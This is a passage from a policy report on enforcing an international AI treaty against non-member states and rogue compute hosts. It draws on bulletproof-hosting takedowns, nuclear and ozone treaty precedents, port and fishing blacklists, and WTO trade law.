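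Germany could raid CyberBunker because it was on German soil. Foreign governments have mostly responded to hosts in Russia with sanctions, which freeze a company's assets and forbid banks and suppliers to deal with it. In February 2025 the United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned Zservers, which they accused of serving the ransomware group LockBit. On 1 July the United States sanctioned a second Russian host, Aeza.

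TechRadar's *Another bulletproof hosting service has been locked down by global law forces* reported that Aeza tried to escape by rebranding. In November the three countries jointly sanctioned Aeza, a British front company, and supporting firms in Serbia and Uzbekistan. *From Darknet to Disinfo* (Vejnbender, 2025) reported that Aeza was still operating in December and that the European Union had not sanctioned it. The Swedish foundation Qurium told Vejnbender that such hosts move their infrastructure to new companies within days of US sanctions.

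The three countries sanctioned a third Russian host, Media Land, on 19 November 2025, but its operator's service did not collapse until April 2026. Intel 471's *A New Era of Bulletproof Hosting Providers Emerge* (2026) cites a Russian court record showing that a Moscow court had placed the operator under house arrest in a payment fraud case. Regular customers then left. The sanctions may have weakened the business, but it collapsed only when Russia itself acted. Arrests by the host's own government do not always shut it down, however. Russia had arrested Aeza's founders in April 2025 over a drug marketplace on its servers, and Aeza survived.

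The European Union unintentionally gave one host time to prepare. In May 2025 it sanctioned PQHosting, which connected a large Russian-linked host called Stark Industries to the internet. News of the decision leaked almost two weeks early, and in that time Stark's network moved to a new brand under a Dutch company, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2026). A year later, Dutch investigators arrested two men and seized more than 800 servers. One of the men says the transfer came before the sanctions and was not an attempt to evade them.

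In July 2026, American prosecutors unsealed charges against three Russians over hosting services linked to more than $62 million in losses, according to Law360's *'Bulletproof Hosting' Providers Indicted For Aiding Hacks*, but Russia does not extradite its citizens. In October the FBI seized the web address of Virtualine, a bulletproof host that also traded under at least five other names. *Officials seize domain of top bulletproof hosting provider Virtualine* (Kapko, 2026) reports that Virtualine had received almost a fifth of the illicit payments to bulletproof hosts that researchers tracked this year. Losing a web address makes it harder for a host to find customers, but it does not remove the servers. Intel 471 finds that the arrests and sanctions since mid-2025 have broken the market into smaller providers without reducing demand.

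Noroozian, Koenders and colleagues (2019), in *Platforms in Everything*, explain why these businesses are so hard to stop, using the records of MaxiDed, a host registered in Dominica that Dutch and Thai police closed in 2018. MaxiDed had no network of its own. It sold access to servers at 394 lawful hosting companies, so it could replace almost any supplier that dropped it. Payment companies could disrupt it until it began taking cryptocurrency. But it earned only $3.4 million in seven years, less than $280,000 of it profit, so the researchers think even slightly higher costs might have ruined it.

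### A factory or a web host

A large training cluster has far fewer ways to escape pressure than a bulletproof host. A 100 MW site with H100 chips could earn as much revenue in about 30 hours as MaxiDed did in seven years, but it could not move to another supplier overnight. The table compares three things that members might want to stop, using the earlier estimates for 90-day runs. It is based on 130-kilogram servers with eight chips each, and a model with a trillion parameters stored at one byte each.

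| | Run of 10^26 FLOP | Run of 10^24 FLOP | Copy of a trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 4,000 servers | 40 servers | One storage drive |
| Weight | 520 tonnes | 5 tonnes | Under 1 kilogram |
| Power | 45 MW | 0.45 MW | None until someone runs it |
| Time to move | A year or more if the new site needs a power connection | Days or weeks | About two hours on a fast internet line |

The owner of a data center used for the largest training runs can rename the company in an afternoon, as bulletproof hosts do, but the building and its power line stay where they are. Members should therefore sanction the site as well as the company, so that a new owner inherits the sanction. A four-month interruption like McColo's would also do more damage to a developer than it did to spammers, who lost some income and then resumed. A developer interrupted in the middle of a run would have to keep paying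 for idle chips.

The smaller run is more like the web host, because its servers fit in one lorry and many ordinary data centres could house them. Pressure on suppliers would mainly raise the run's costs, which are small anyway, so having lawful cloud companies check their customers would probably achieve more.

Once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone can copy them, so closing one host achieves almost nothing. Members can prevent the copying only by acting before publication.

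### Compute at sea and in orbit

A developer would find it hard to escape every government by moving to sea. A state's ordinary law applies up to 12 nautical miles from its coast. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, it also has exclusive jurisdiction over artificial islands in its economic zone, which can extend to 200 nautical miles. Grimmelmann cites a court ruling that upheld Italy's order against the "Republic of Rose Island", a 400-square-metre platform seven miles offshore, and another that blocked a planned island nation off Florida.

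On the high seas, a ship is under the jurisdiction of its flag state, the country that registers it. Other states may not normally board it without that country's consent, so members would have to press the flag state as they would any other host. If the flag state removes the ship from its register, the ship loses that protection, because any navy may board a ship without nationality. A data centre moored in one place for years could arguably count as either a ship or an artificial island, so an AI agreement should state which rules apply.

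Under the convention's special rule for pirate radio, Bates's former business, states that receive unauthorised broadcasts from the high seas may arrest the broadcasters and seize their equipment. Members of an AI agreement could give each other a similar right over their own ships, though it would not bind flag states outside the agreement.

A floating cluster would also be easy to notice. A ship that generated 45 MW with diesel engines would burn roughly 200 tonnes of fuel a day, so tankers would have to refuel it throughout the run. The ship would need a crew, insurance and occasional access to a port.

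The state that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction over it in orbit under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which also requires states to authorise and supervise what their companies do in space. Under a 1972 convention, a state is liable for damage a satellite causes if it launched the satellite, arranged the launch or provided the launch site, so several states may be liable for one satellite. But the drafters had collisions and falling debris in mind, and the convention probably does not cover harm from a model trained on board.

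An AI agreement would need to make both the registering state and the launching state responsible for training done in orbit. Members should inspect a satellite before launch, because they would have little chance to do so afterwards. Power limits the size of an orbital cluster. The International Space Station's solar panels produce at most about 120 kilowatts, and the 320 chips needed for a training run of 10^24 operations draw almost four times that on the ground.

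### Which suppliers to press first

Members should begin with measures that take effect quickly and are easy to reverse, and leave those that fall on individual workers until last.

That puts network companies first. They disconnected McColo in a day and could have reconnected it just as fast. They should cut the site's own links and not the country's, which hospitals and banks also use. Disconnection keeps out customers who rent the chips remotely and stops the site from serving users abroad. It does much less to stop a developer whose staff and data are already in the building. Every network company that could connect the site has to take part, since McColo needed only one willing reseller to get back online.

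The next target is payments. MaxiDed could run on cryptocurrency because it took in only about $460,000 a year. A site with a billion dollars in annual rent has to pay for electricity, wages and loans mostly in ordinary money. Members should keep the decision secret until it takes effect and sanction known sister companies on the same day, or the host will do what Stark's operators appear to have done.

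Payment sanctions can be very harsh on individuals. *It sure looks like the Trump administration is weaponizing sanctions* (Whittaker, 2026) describes how a Canadian judge at the International Criminal Court lost the use of a credit card, an Amazon account and Microsoft-hosted email after the United States sanctioned her. Members should decide on sanctions jointly and give those affected a quick way to appeal.

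Insurers usually renew cover once a year, so a refusal to renew may take months to have an effect. That effect can be large for a site with loans, because lenders may demand repayment if the site loses its insurance.

Withholding maintenance is slower still. If 5 percent of the chips failed each year and the owner could not replace them, a site that started with 32,000 would still have about 26,000 after four years. Power and cooling equipment is a better target, because one failed transformer can stop much of a site and a large one can take more than a year to replace. This measure is suited to use against a host with enough cash to ignore the other measures.

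Finally, members could forbid their citizens to work at the site, which would disrupt a large cluster because few people know how to run one. Members should set a date for leaving, exempt cleaners and electricians, and protect anyone who reports a prohibited run. The host may respond by preventing engineers from leaving, so members should warn the engineers privately before announcing the ban.

If a training run will finish within a month, only the network and payment measures are likely to take effect in time, and neither switches off the chips. Members would have to use them to persuade the host government to cut the power, or accept that the run will finish and try to stop the developer from selling the model.

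## Applying pressure when many states are outside the agreement

Listing and penalties can work before every state has joined an agreement, but only if members control something that outsiders need and cannot get elsewhere. Past attempts have had mixed results. Trade restrictions and money helped bring every state in the world into the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. India put up with limits on nuclear trade for 34 years, then won an exemption without giving up its nuclear weapons.

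### What the MIRI draft would do to non-members

A single outsider could defeat the purpose of the proposed ban on superintelligence, AI that far outperforms people at every mental task, by building such a system. In the draft of the ban on the website If Anyone Builds It, a 15-member council takes most decisions by majority. In the revised version of November 2025, the council starts with only the United States and China, and each has a veto.

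According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), members would only have to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" that other members take to police outsiders. A member could therefore stay out of a sanctions campaign, but it could hardly let its companies replace the suppliers that other members had withdrawn.

Under both versions, members would refuse to sell AI chips and chip-making machines to non-members in all but exceptional cases. Chip sales between members would normally go ahead. Exports of other advanced chips to non-members, including the kind in phones, would need authorisation. Non-members could still rent chips in members' data centres, monitored by inspectors, although *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* suggests that members could end this access.

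Neither version bans imports of AI services from non-members. The MIRI Technical Governance Team proposes that ban in a separate essay on states outside the agreement. Companies in those states would not pay for monitoring, so without a ban they could undercut companies in member states. The undercut companies would then lobby their governments to leave the agreement or never join it.

The same essay proposes rewards for joining. New members could use the coalition's data centres for beneficial work, and richer members would give poorer ones technical help and pay a larger share of the monitoring costs. Small countries have the most reason to hesitate, because those costs are large relative to their economies and they have less intelligence infrastructure of their own.

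Members would also forbid their citizens to fund, teach or otherwise help banned research anywhere. The MIRI team wants researchers to risk arrest if they move abroad to do such work. The revised draft estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so even a few who moved could make a difference to a small programme.

If an outsider still tried to build superintelligence, members could take what the draft calls "protective actions". They would normally begin with trade sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, they could sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb the site. They would have to explain publicly what they were targeting and what would make them stop.

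Members would promise not to retaliate against each other for such actions, but that promise would not bind the target or its allies outside the agreement. In the revised version, the council reviews every action but decides by consensus, so the United States or China could block it from condemning their own strikes.

### If the United States or China stays out

The MIRI team believes that a coalition led by the United States and China could attract or restrain nearly everyone else. One of them would not be enough, because the team estimates that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both stopped but did nothing about other countries, the team estimates that the next competitor would probably catch up within a couple of years.

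A great power outside the agreement could also protect havens. If the United States stayed out, it could sell Nvidia chips to any host. The Netherlands and South Korea could respond by withholding lithography machines and memory, but they would be acting against an ally that helps defend them. If China stayed out, its small chip industry could still supply a few hosts.

MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) replies that rivals do work together when they face a serious enough threat, as Britain and the Soviet Union did against Nazi Germany. The comparison helps explain why the United States and China might join, but it assumes that they already agree about the danger. Britain and the Soviet Union could both see the German army, whereas MIRI accepts that in mid-2025 neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough to stop. *Local Detours on a Narrow Path* similarly criticizes another treaty proposal,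 which it finds clear-headed but too detached from political incentives and enforcement.

A group such as the European Union, Japan, Britain, South Korea and Canada could start applying pressure without the United States. Together they produce more than a quarter of the world's GDP, so losing access to their markets would matter to a developer. However, the United States could threaten each of them separately, and one defection would encourage the next. The group might be able to deal with small havens, but it could not stop the leading American developers.

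Even a treaty that includes both countries might only gain time, because better algorithms keep reducing the amount of hardware a developer needs. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that steering AI's development may be more feasible than restricting it. The MIRI draft would restrict research into such algorithms, but the restriction would bind only members. The MIRI team expects that a rogue state with few chips would need many years of research to offset the coalition's advantage.

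Members also need to know what they can do if an outsider starts to catch up. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that the NATO countries and China sign and that some weaker states do not. Finke recommends letting a member withdraw at four months' notice, because the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre so far is about four months. A member that saw an outsider start building could then leave in time to stay ahead.

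The MIRI draft requires 12 months' notice of withdrawal and makes the departing state give up or disable its large chip clusters. These terms protect better against a member that plans to become a haven, but a government that fears being overtaken may refuse to sign them. A possible compromise is to allow a shorter notice period only when the treaty's technical staff confirm that a non-member state is catching up.

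### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Seven exporting countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on common conditions for nuclear sales. Each member applies the group's guidelines, which are not a treaty, through its own export laws.

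At first the Nuclear Suppliers Group required safeguards, meaning international inspections and accounting, only on the items its members sold. A buyer could therefore run an inspected reactor next to a weapons plant that nobody inspected. After the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme in 1991, members agreed in 1992 to sell reactors and fuel only to countries with safeguards on all their nuclear activities. The five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises were exempt.

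This shut out India, Pakistan and Israel, which had never joined the NPT. India could not join as a nuclear power because the treaty recognises only countries that tested a weapon before 1967. It had little uranium of its own, and by 2008 its reactors were running at about half their capacity. But the restrictions did not stop its weapons programme, and India tested five more devices in 1998.

#### How India got its exemption

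In 2005 President George W. Bush, who wanted India as a partner in Asia, offered it civil nuclear trade. Scoop's *Nuclear Suppliers Group approves Indian exemption* (2008) explains that the agreement could not take effect unless all 45 members of the group consented to exempt India from the group's rules.

India promised to separate its civilian and military facilities and put the civilian ones under safeguards. It also promised to give inspectors wider powers at the civilian sites and to refuse to export enrichment and reprocessing technology to countries that lacked it. In its waiver, the Nuclear Suppliers Group recorded India's further promises to follow the group's export guidelines, continue its voluntary halt to nuclear tests and support talks on a treaty to end production of material for bombs.

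Members met in August 2008 but could not agree. India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, rejected "prescriptive conditionalities". The Arms Control Association, a Washington research group, reported that Indian officials objected most strongly to any clause that would end trade after another test.

Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland raised objections. When the group met again in September, small committees drafted wording on each dispute and the United States passed it to India for approval. Varadarajan (2008) reported that India accepted a final draft shortly before 11:30 on the Friday night, but Austria, Ireland and New Zealand still had not agreed. China named no specific objection and said it needed clearance from Beijing.

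Mukherjee had issued a statement that day repeating India's pledges. Austria gave way on Saturday after about 90 more minutes of talks, once it had what it considered a formal promise, according to China Daily's *Nuclear supplier countries approve US-India deal* (2008). *Atomic Club Votes to End Restrictions on India* reported that the US secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, had made at least two dozen calls in two days, including one to China's foreign minister early that morning. The nuclear policy expert Jeffrey Lewis (2008) wrote that Bush apparently had to intervene with President Hu Jintao to overcome Chinese resistance, and wondered what China had received in return.

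The Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted the waiver for India by consensus on 6 September 2008 (*NSG Public Statement*, 2008). Leaders in Paris and Moscow were among those who welcomed it as historic (Srivastava, *NSG Waiver for India*, 2008). French and Russian companies could now sell reactors to India.

Members still disagreed about what they had approved. New Zealand expected the waiver to "become null and void" if India tested again, and Japan and Ireland made similar statements. But the waiver contains no clause that ends trade automatically. The US Congress soon approved the US agreement with India, by 298 votes to 117 in the House and 86 to 13 in the Senate, according to Disarmament Diplomacy.

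#### Did the waiver bring India in or reward it for staying out?

In *Statement by Prime Minister Dr. Manmohan Singh on the Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2008), India's prime minister welcomed an end to his country's "decades long isolation from the nuclear mainstream". Supporters can point to real changes. India put 14 of its 22 reactors under safeguards by 2014 and has not tested a weapon since 1998. Between 2016 and 2018 it joined three other export control groups, which cover missiles, conventional arms, and chemical and biological materials. Imported fuel helped raise its reactors' output to nearly 80 percent of capacity by 2012.

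WILPF, a women's peace organisation, argued that the waiver broke the NPT's rules and undermined efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. India kept eight reactors outside safeguards, and every tonne of uranium it imported for power stations freed a tonne of its own for other uses, including weapons. The Stockholm institute SIPRI estimated that India had 60 to 70 warheads in 2009 and about 180 in 2025. The Arms Control Association considered the wider inspection powers largely symbolic, because inspectors would still have no access to the weapons sector.

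The waiver also made the rules harder to defend elsewhere. China joined the group in 2004, having already built one reactor for Pakistan and agreed to build another. It later supplied four more, two at Chashma and two much larger ones at Karachi, and work on a fifth began in 2024. Pakistan had no exemption, but China argued that an agreement from before 2004 covered the sales. Other members did not accept this argument, but they did not stop the sales. China might have sold the reactors without the waiver, but after 2008 the United States was in a weak position to complain.

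India applied for full membership of the group in 2016, but China insisted that new members should belong to the NPT. Sood, in *India and Non-Proliferation Export Control Regimes*, blames the stand-off at the June meeting in Seoul partly on bad timing, because China's position had changed since 2008. The bid has been stalled since that meeting, so India follows guidelines that it has no vote on.

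Both readings are partly right. The waiver brought more reactors under inspection, which 34 years of denial had failed to do. But members gave up most of their influence at once, in return for promises that did not restrict the weapons programme. They could have made the waiver expire every few years unless they renewed it, and required new safeguards for each renewal.

An AI coalition could repeat the uranium mistake by sharing compute. Suppose a state has 10,000 chips and uses half of them for lawful services. If members let it run those services in their data centres, it frees 5,000 chips at home for a prohibited run. Members should therefore share compute only with states that declare all their chips and admit inspectors to every large site. This condition would be the AI version of the group's 1992 rule.

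### The Montreal Protocol's ban on trade with non-members

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer, mainly the CFCs then common in refrigerators and spray cans. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about the MIRI treaty by one of its co-authors, cites the protocol as an interesting precedent. Negotiators feared that factories would move to countries outside the protocol, much as AI developers might.

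They responded by banning trade in the chemicals with non-members, ending imports in 1990 and exports in 1993. The ban also covered products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A country that stayed out therefore lost both its suppliers and its best export markets. South Korea, which exported many such products, joined in 1992.

Poorer countries also had ten extra years to meet the limits, and in 1990 members agreed to create a fund to pay their additional costs. China and India had refused to join without financial help; China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Rich members have since paid more than $4 billion into the fund. In 2009 the protocol became the first UN environmental treaty that every UN member state had joined, and countries have phased out about 99 percent of the chemicals it originally covered.

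Because the trade ban and the fund began at almost the same time, nobody can tell exactly how much each contributed. China's and India's demands suggest that the ban alone would not have been enough to bring in large developing countries. The protocol was also easier to join than an AI treaty would be, because chemical companies were developing substitutes for CFCs. A developer that wants a more capable model has no equally good substitute for a large training run. Customs officers can also test a refrigerator for CFCs, but they cannot test a model to find out where it was trained.

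The Montreal Protocol's rule for taking effect would still be useful for AI. The protocol required ratification by at least 11 countries that together accounted for at least two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals it restricted, which assured early members that they would not be restricting themselves alone. An AI treaty could set a similar minimum share of the world's AI chips. The United States had almost three-quarters of advanced computing clusters in 2025, so a two-thirds rule would give it a veto over whether the treaty took effect. A lower share would avoid that but leave early members with less power over outsiders.

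The other rule lets members trade with a non-member that meets the limits and supplies the data to prove it. Members of an AI treaty should copy this rule, because some places cannot easily sign. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, is not a party to the NPT but accepts nuclear inspections through an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. The revised MIRI draft suggests a similar arrangement for AI. A list should therefore name states for what they allow, not merely for failing to sign.

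### Lists run by buyers

#### Ships

A group of states can also pressure outsiders by controlling access to its own market. Since 1982, European port authorities, later joined by Canada, have coordinated inspections of foreign ships under the Paris Memorandum. They use the results to put each flag state on a white, grey or black list, whether or not it consents or belongs to the agreement.

The ranking depends on how often inspectors detain a country's ships because of serious faults. The long-standing formula allows for a detention rate of 7 percent and a margin for chance:

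*limit = 0.07N ± (0.5 + 1.645 × √(0.0651N))*

A flag state with 1,000 ship inspections over three years goes on the black list if 84 or more lead to detention and on the white list if 56 or fewer do. A state with only 100 inspections needs 12 detentions to be blacklisted, which is a higher rate, because a few unlucky results could otherwise decide its ranking. A list of states under an AI treaty could allow for false alarms in the same way.

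Ships from blacklisted flags face more frequent inspections, and ports can ban a ship after repeated detentions. Owners of good ships therefore have a reason to leave a bad registry. Turkey was on the black list in the early 2000s and reached the white list by the end of the decade. Across all flags, the share of inspections that ended in detention fell from more than 9 percent in 2000 to just over 3 percent in 2010. Other safety rules also changed in those years, so the lists account for only part of the improvement.

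The method does not work on ships that do not need these ports. Since 2022, many old tankers carrying Russian oil have switched to obscure or fake registries and sailed to buyers elsewhere. An AI developer that sells nothing in member states could ignore a market ban in the same way.

#### Fish

Since 2010, the European Union has used access to its fish market to press countries that fail to control illegal fishing. The European Commission first warns a country with a yellow card and discusses reforms with it. If the country does too little, it gets a red card and EU members stop buying fish caught by its vessels. By the end of 2023, the Commission had warned more than 25 countries and given seven of them a red card.

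Most of the warned countries avoided a ban, and some changed quickly. South Korea received a warning in November 2013, strengthened its fishing law and satisfied the Commission by April 2015. Sri Lanka sold €74 million worth of fish to the EU in 2013, lost that market in early 2015, and regained access in June 2016 after improving its monitoring of vessels.

Belize and Guinea also got their bans lifted. Cambodia, which sold hardly any fish to the EU, has been under a ban since 2014. These results are a better measure of what governments did to satisfy the Commission than of illegal fishing, because vessels can change flags and sell their catch elsewhere. But they suggest that a warning works best on a country that stands to lose sales in the issuer's market.

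The fishing system is probably the better model for an AI treaty with few members. It needs no worldwide vote, starts with a private discussion and gives the host a clear way to regain access.

### When partial membership is enough

The cases suggest four conditions for pressure to work. Members must control something the outsider needs, such as a market for fish. No rival can be willing to supply it instead, whereas China did so for Pakistan. Joining must leave the outsider better off than staying out, which required a fund in the case of the Montreal Protocol. Exceptions must be rare, because a government that expects one can wait for it.

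A rival patron or the prospect of an early exemption can make it worthwhile for a host to stay outside the agreement. Suppose a host earns $120 million a year from a large site and would pay $20 million a year to comply, so it gives up $140 million by joining. If joining brings $40 million in rewards and avoids a $200 million loss from exclusion from members' markets and supplies, it is worth $240 million a year and is clearly the better choice. But if a rival patron replaces 60 percent of what members withhold, exclusion costs the host only $80 million. Joining is then worth $120 million, less than the $140 million the host would give up, so it stays out. A 60 percent chance of an early exemption would have almost the same effect.

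*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models two rival countries that must each pay for monitoring if they join an agreement. Each joins only if cooperation is still better than a race after that expense. If monitoring catches cheating at an average rate of *m* times a month, the chance of catching a secret project within *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*). With the paper's example values, deterrence requires *mw* to be at least 0.38, but the countries will pay for an *m* of no more than about 0.056, or one detection every 18 months. Members therefore need at least about seven months in which they can still catch the project.

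That model doesn't include non-members. If watching them doubled each member's monitoring bill, members would pay for only half as much monitoring per rival, and the agreement would be possible only if projects took about 14 months or longer. The payoffs are illustrative, but they show why the richest members should pay most of the cost of watching non-members.

The table applies the four conditions to three kinds of state, on the assumption that both the United States and China have joined.

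| Condition | Small state with no chip industry | Gulf state | Nuclear-armed state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members control what it needs | Yes for large runs, only partly for small ones | Yes: chips, cloud customers and defence | Partly, as it may have its own chips or large stocks |
| No rival patron | Probably | Probably | Doubtful, as it may be a patron itself |
| Joining is cheaper | Yes, if members pay for inspectors | Yes, if members guarantee chips for lawful work | Only if it fears the technology or values the trade |
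| Exceptions are unlikely | Yes | Doubtful, because it has valuable allies | No |

A small state should be the easiest to persuade. A regulator with 20 staff might cost $2 million a year, which members could pay, and a country with few chips would gain more from access to shared compute than from taxing an occasional training run. Members should offer both before a large site exists. They would still need customs checks and for cloud companies to check their customers, because a few hundred chips could reach the country without its government's knowledge.

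A Gulf state has less use for free compute because it can afford its own, but it wants a dependable supply of chips and foreign customers for its data centres. Members should offer it long-term licences in return for inspections, including at government sites, and state in advance that a violation will suspend the licences. The main danger is that the United States would excuse a close ally, as it excused India. If the United States or China stayed outside the treaty, either could become the Gulf's supplier, and pressure from the remaining members would probably fail.

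A nuclear-armed state can resist most of the escalating measures in the MIRI draft. The MIRI team cites the sanctions on North Korea as an example of how to treat an outsider, but North Korea kept its weapons. The team also wants the agreement to have at least as many members as the NPT, which has 191 parties, yet four countries have built nuclear weapons outside the NPT or after leaving it. Even one such exception would be a failure if AI is as dangerous as nuclear war, as MIRI believes. Bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could start the kind of war that the agreement is meant to prevent.

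Members could still limit such a country's imported chips and offer it renewable access to lawful trade in return for inspections. They should not accept a split between civilian and military sites like India's, because the same chips can serve both. If the government refuses, members can slow its work but probably cannot stop it. They would then need to persuade the government that a dangerous model threatens its survival too.

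## Keeping penalties within trade law

Most of the likely hosts, including Malaysia, the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO). Its more than 160 members have promised not to single each other out in trade, and a penalty on an AI haven would single out the host. The host could complain to the WTO. A panel, usually of three trade experts, would then decide whether the penalty breaks a rule and whether an exception excuses it.

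### Three penalties and the rules they break

The WTO's agreement on goods, the GATT, requires a member that gives an advantage to one country to give it to every other member. The GATT also forbids most bans and quotas on imports and exports. Members may charge tariffs, but only up to the ceiling each has promised for each product.

The agreement on services, the GATS, also requires equal treatment of "like" services and suppliers. Beyond that, each WTO member chose which kinds of service to open to foreign companies. Many opened computer services in the 1990s, when nobody was selling access to AI models, so a WTO panel would have to decide whether those promises cover AI.

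If members of an AI treaty stop selling AI chips to a listed host, they break trade law's rule against export bans. They also break its rule of equal treatment, because other countries can still buy the chips.

A ban on AI services from the host would break the equal-treatment rule if those services are "like" the ones that treaty members still admit from other countries. Any treaty member that had promised to open its market to such services would also be breaking that promise.

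The third penalty is a general tariff on the host's goods. Suppose a treaty member has promised to charge a tariff of no more than 10 percent on shirts and currently charges every country 2 percent. Raising the host's rate to 25 percent would break both that promise and the rule of equal treatment. Raising it to 8 percent while everyone else still pays 2 percent would keep the promise but break the equal-treatment rule.

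Brazil is challenging tariffs of this kind. The WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) reports that the United States has imposed additional duties of 25 percent and 12.5 percent on most Brazilian products because it objects to Brazilian policies. In November, the United States blocked Brazil's first request for a panel, but under WTO rules a second request normally succeeds.

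### Panama's complaint against Argentina

The closest precedent for a list of AI havens is a list of tax havens. In 2013 Argentina divided countries into those that cooperated on tax information and those that did not, and applied tougher rules to business with the second group. Panama, which was in that group, complained about eight of the rules.

One rule treated all interest paid to a lender in an uncooperative country as profit. At a tax rate of 35 percent, Argentina would take $35 of every $100 in interest, whatever the lender's costs. Another rule presumed that money arriving from such a country was unexplained wealth unless the taxpayer could show otherwise. Other rules restricted foreign reinsurers, company branches and purchases of foreign currency.

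Panama argued that Argentina treated companies differently only because of where they were based, so their services must be "like". Argentina replied that it could not check the taxes of people who used companies in uncooperative countries. *US. Responses to Panel’s Questions Following the Third Party Session* (Office of the US Trade Representative, 2014) quotes Argentina's argument that this made the two groups of suppliers "not like" from a regulatory point of view.

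The panel sided with Panama on this point in 2015. It accepted that Argentina needed most of the rules to enforce its tax laws, but objected to how Argentina chose countries for the list. Argentina counted a country as cooperative once it started negotiating an agreement to share information. According to IELP Blog's *WTO Panel Report on Argentine “Sanctions” Against Panama Tax Haven* (2015), Argentina moved Panama to the cooperative group in 2014, during the case, although Panama had not agreed to share anything. IELP Blog's *WTO Complaints About Discrimination Against Other Countries* (2015) notes that Argentina then used Panama's new status as a defence.

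Both sides appealed to the Appellate Body, the WTO's appeal court. In *Argentina* (2016), it explained that services are "like" if they compete with each other. A panel can presume this when a government distinguishes between suppliers only by their country of origin. But the panel in this case had said that countries were on the list because of their regulations, so it had to compare the services and what customers wanted from them. It began the comparison, declared it impossible and found the services "like" anyway.

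The Appellate Body reversed that finding, and with it the finding of a violation. Tucker (2016), in *How to Disappear a Panel Report*, points out that this reversal alone undid all of the panel's major findings. The Appellate Body never decided whether the services were "like". It also held that a good reason for treating suppliers differently does not make the treatment equal, so a government has to argue its reasons under the exceptions.

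The Peninsula reported that similar disputes were still possible after the ruling, but that governments could restrict trade with tax havens to enforce their own laws if they did so consistently. The ruling is also a single precedent. Delimatsis and Hoekman note in *National Tax Regulation, Voluntary International Standards, and the GATS* that no earlier dispute over financial services had reached the Appellate Body.

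Under the ruling, a host cannot successfully challenge an AI list merely by showing that it is listed, provided that treaty members chose it for its laws and conduct. It would need evidence that its AI services compete with those from unlisted states. That may not be hard to find, because many customers want a cheap, capable model and do not care where the developer trained it. Treaty members should therefore expect to lose this argument and prepare a defence under the exceptions. They could avoid much of the problem by requiring training records from every seller, wherever it is based.

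### The general exceptions and the shrimp case

Both agreements let governments break the rules for certain purposes, such as protecting human life or public morals. The GATT also lets them do so to conserve natural resources. Even then, a government must not discriminate arbitrarily between countries in similar conditions or use the exception to protect its own industry.

The leading case on these limits concerns a US ban on shrimp imports. Shrimp nets can drown sea turtles, so the United States used a 1989 law to ban shrimp from countries that did not protect turtles as well as it did. In practice, it wanted their trawlers to fit nets with escape hatches for turtles. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that the ban served conservation, even though it pressed other countries to change their laws, but ruled against the way the United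 States had applied it.

The United States had insisted on essentially the same hatch everywhere, whatever else a country did to protect turtles. It had negotiated a turtle treaty with countries in the Americas but made no serious attempt to negotiate one with the four countries that complained. It gave Caribbean countries three years to adapt and the complainants about four months. Countries that it refused to certify got no hearing, written reasons or appeal. US officials also turned away shrimp caught by boats using the hatch if the boat's country had no certificate.

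The United States then agreed to accept programmes that were comparably effective and opened talks with countries around the Indian Ocean. Malaysia complained again and lost in 2001. The Appellate Body held that the United States had to negotiate seriously and in good faith but did not have to reach an agreement. A host therefore cannot block a penalty simply by refusing to sign an AI treaty, but treaty members have to offer it real talks before imposing one.

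For AI, the obvious purpose is protecting human life. Experts disagree about how dangerous advanced models are, but that would not necessarily rule out the defence. In a 2001 case about asbestos, the Appellate Body said a government may rely in good faith on a respected minority of scientists. Treaty members would still have to show that no milder measure would work as well. A total ban on chip sales would be hard to defend if the host offered to use the chips only under inspection.

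The general tariff would almost certainly fail because it would cover goods, such as shirts, that have no connection to the danger from AI. The ban on shrimp caught in ways that endanger sea turtles, by contrast, applied to the product that caused the harm. Treaty members that give poor countries voluntary tariff discounts could withdraw them from havens with less legal risk. But in 2004 the Appellate Body rejected an EU scheme that gave extra discounts to 12 countries affected by drug trafficking, because it had no criteria by which other countries could qualify. Any withdrawal would therefore need criteria that apply to every country in the scheme.

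### Who decides what counts as a security threat

The GATT's security exception allows a government to take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, but only if the action relates to nuclear materials, relates to arms or other goods that supply a military, or is taken during a war or other "emergency in international relations". The services agreement has a similar clause.

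The United States holds that each government judges for itself whether the security exception applies. The WTO (2019) published the first panel ruling on this question, in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia. From 2016 Russia required Ukrainian goods bound for Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan to enter its territory through Belarus, and it barred some goods altogether. Russia argued that the panel had no power to review a security measure. The United States, a third party to the dispute, agreed that the panel could make no findings.

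The panel disagreed and decided for itself whether there was an emergency, which it described as armed conflict, the threat of it, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. Ordinary political or economic quarrels do not qualify. The panel let Russia define its own security interests, provided Russia did so in good faith. The further a situation is from war, the more clearly a government has to explain what it is protecting. The panel asked only whether the measures could plausibly serve those interests and let Russia judge whether they were necessary.

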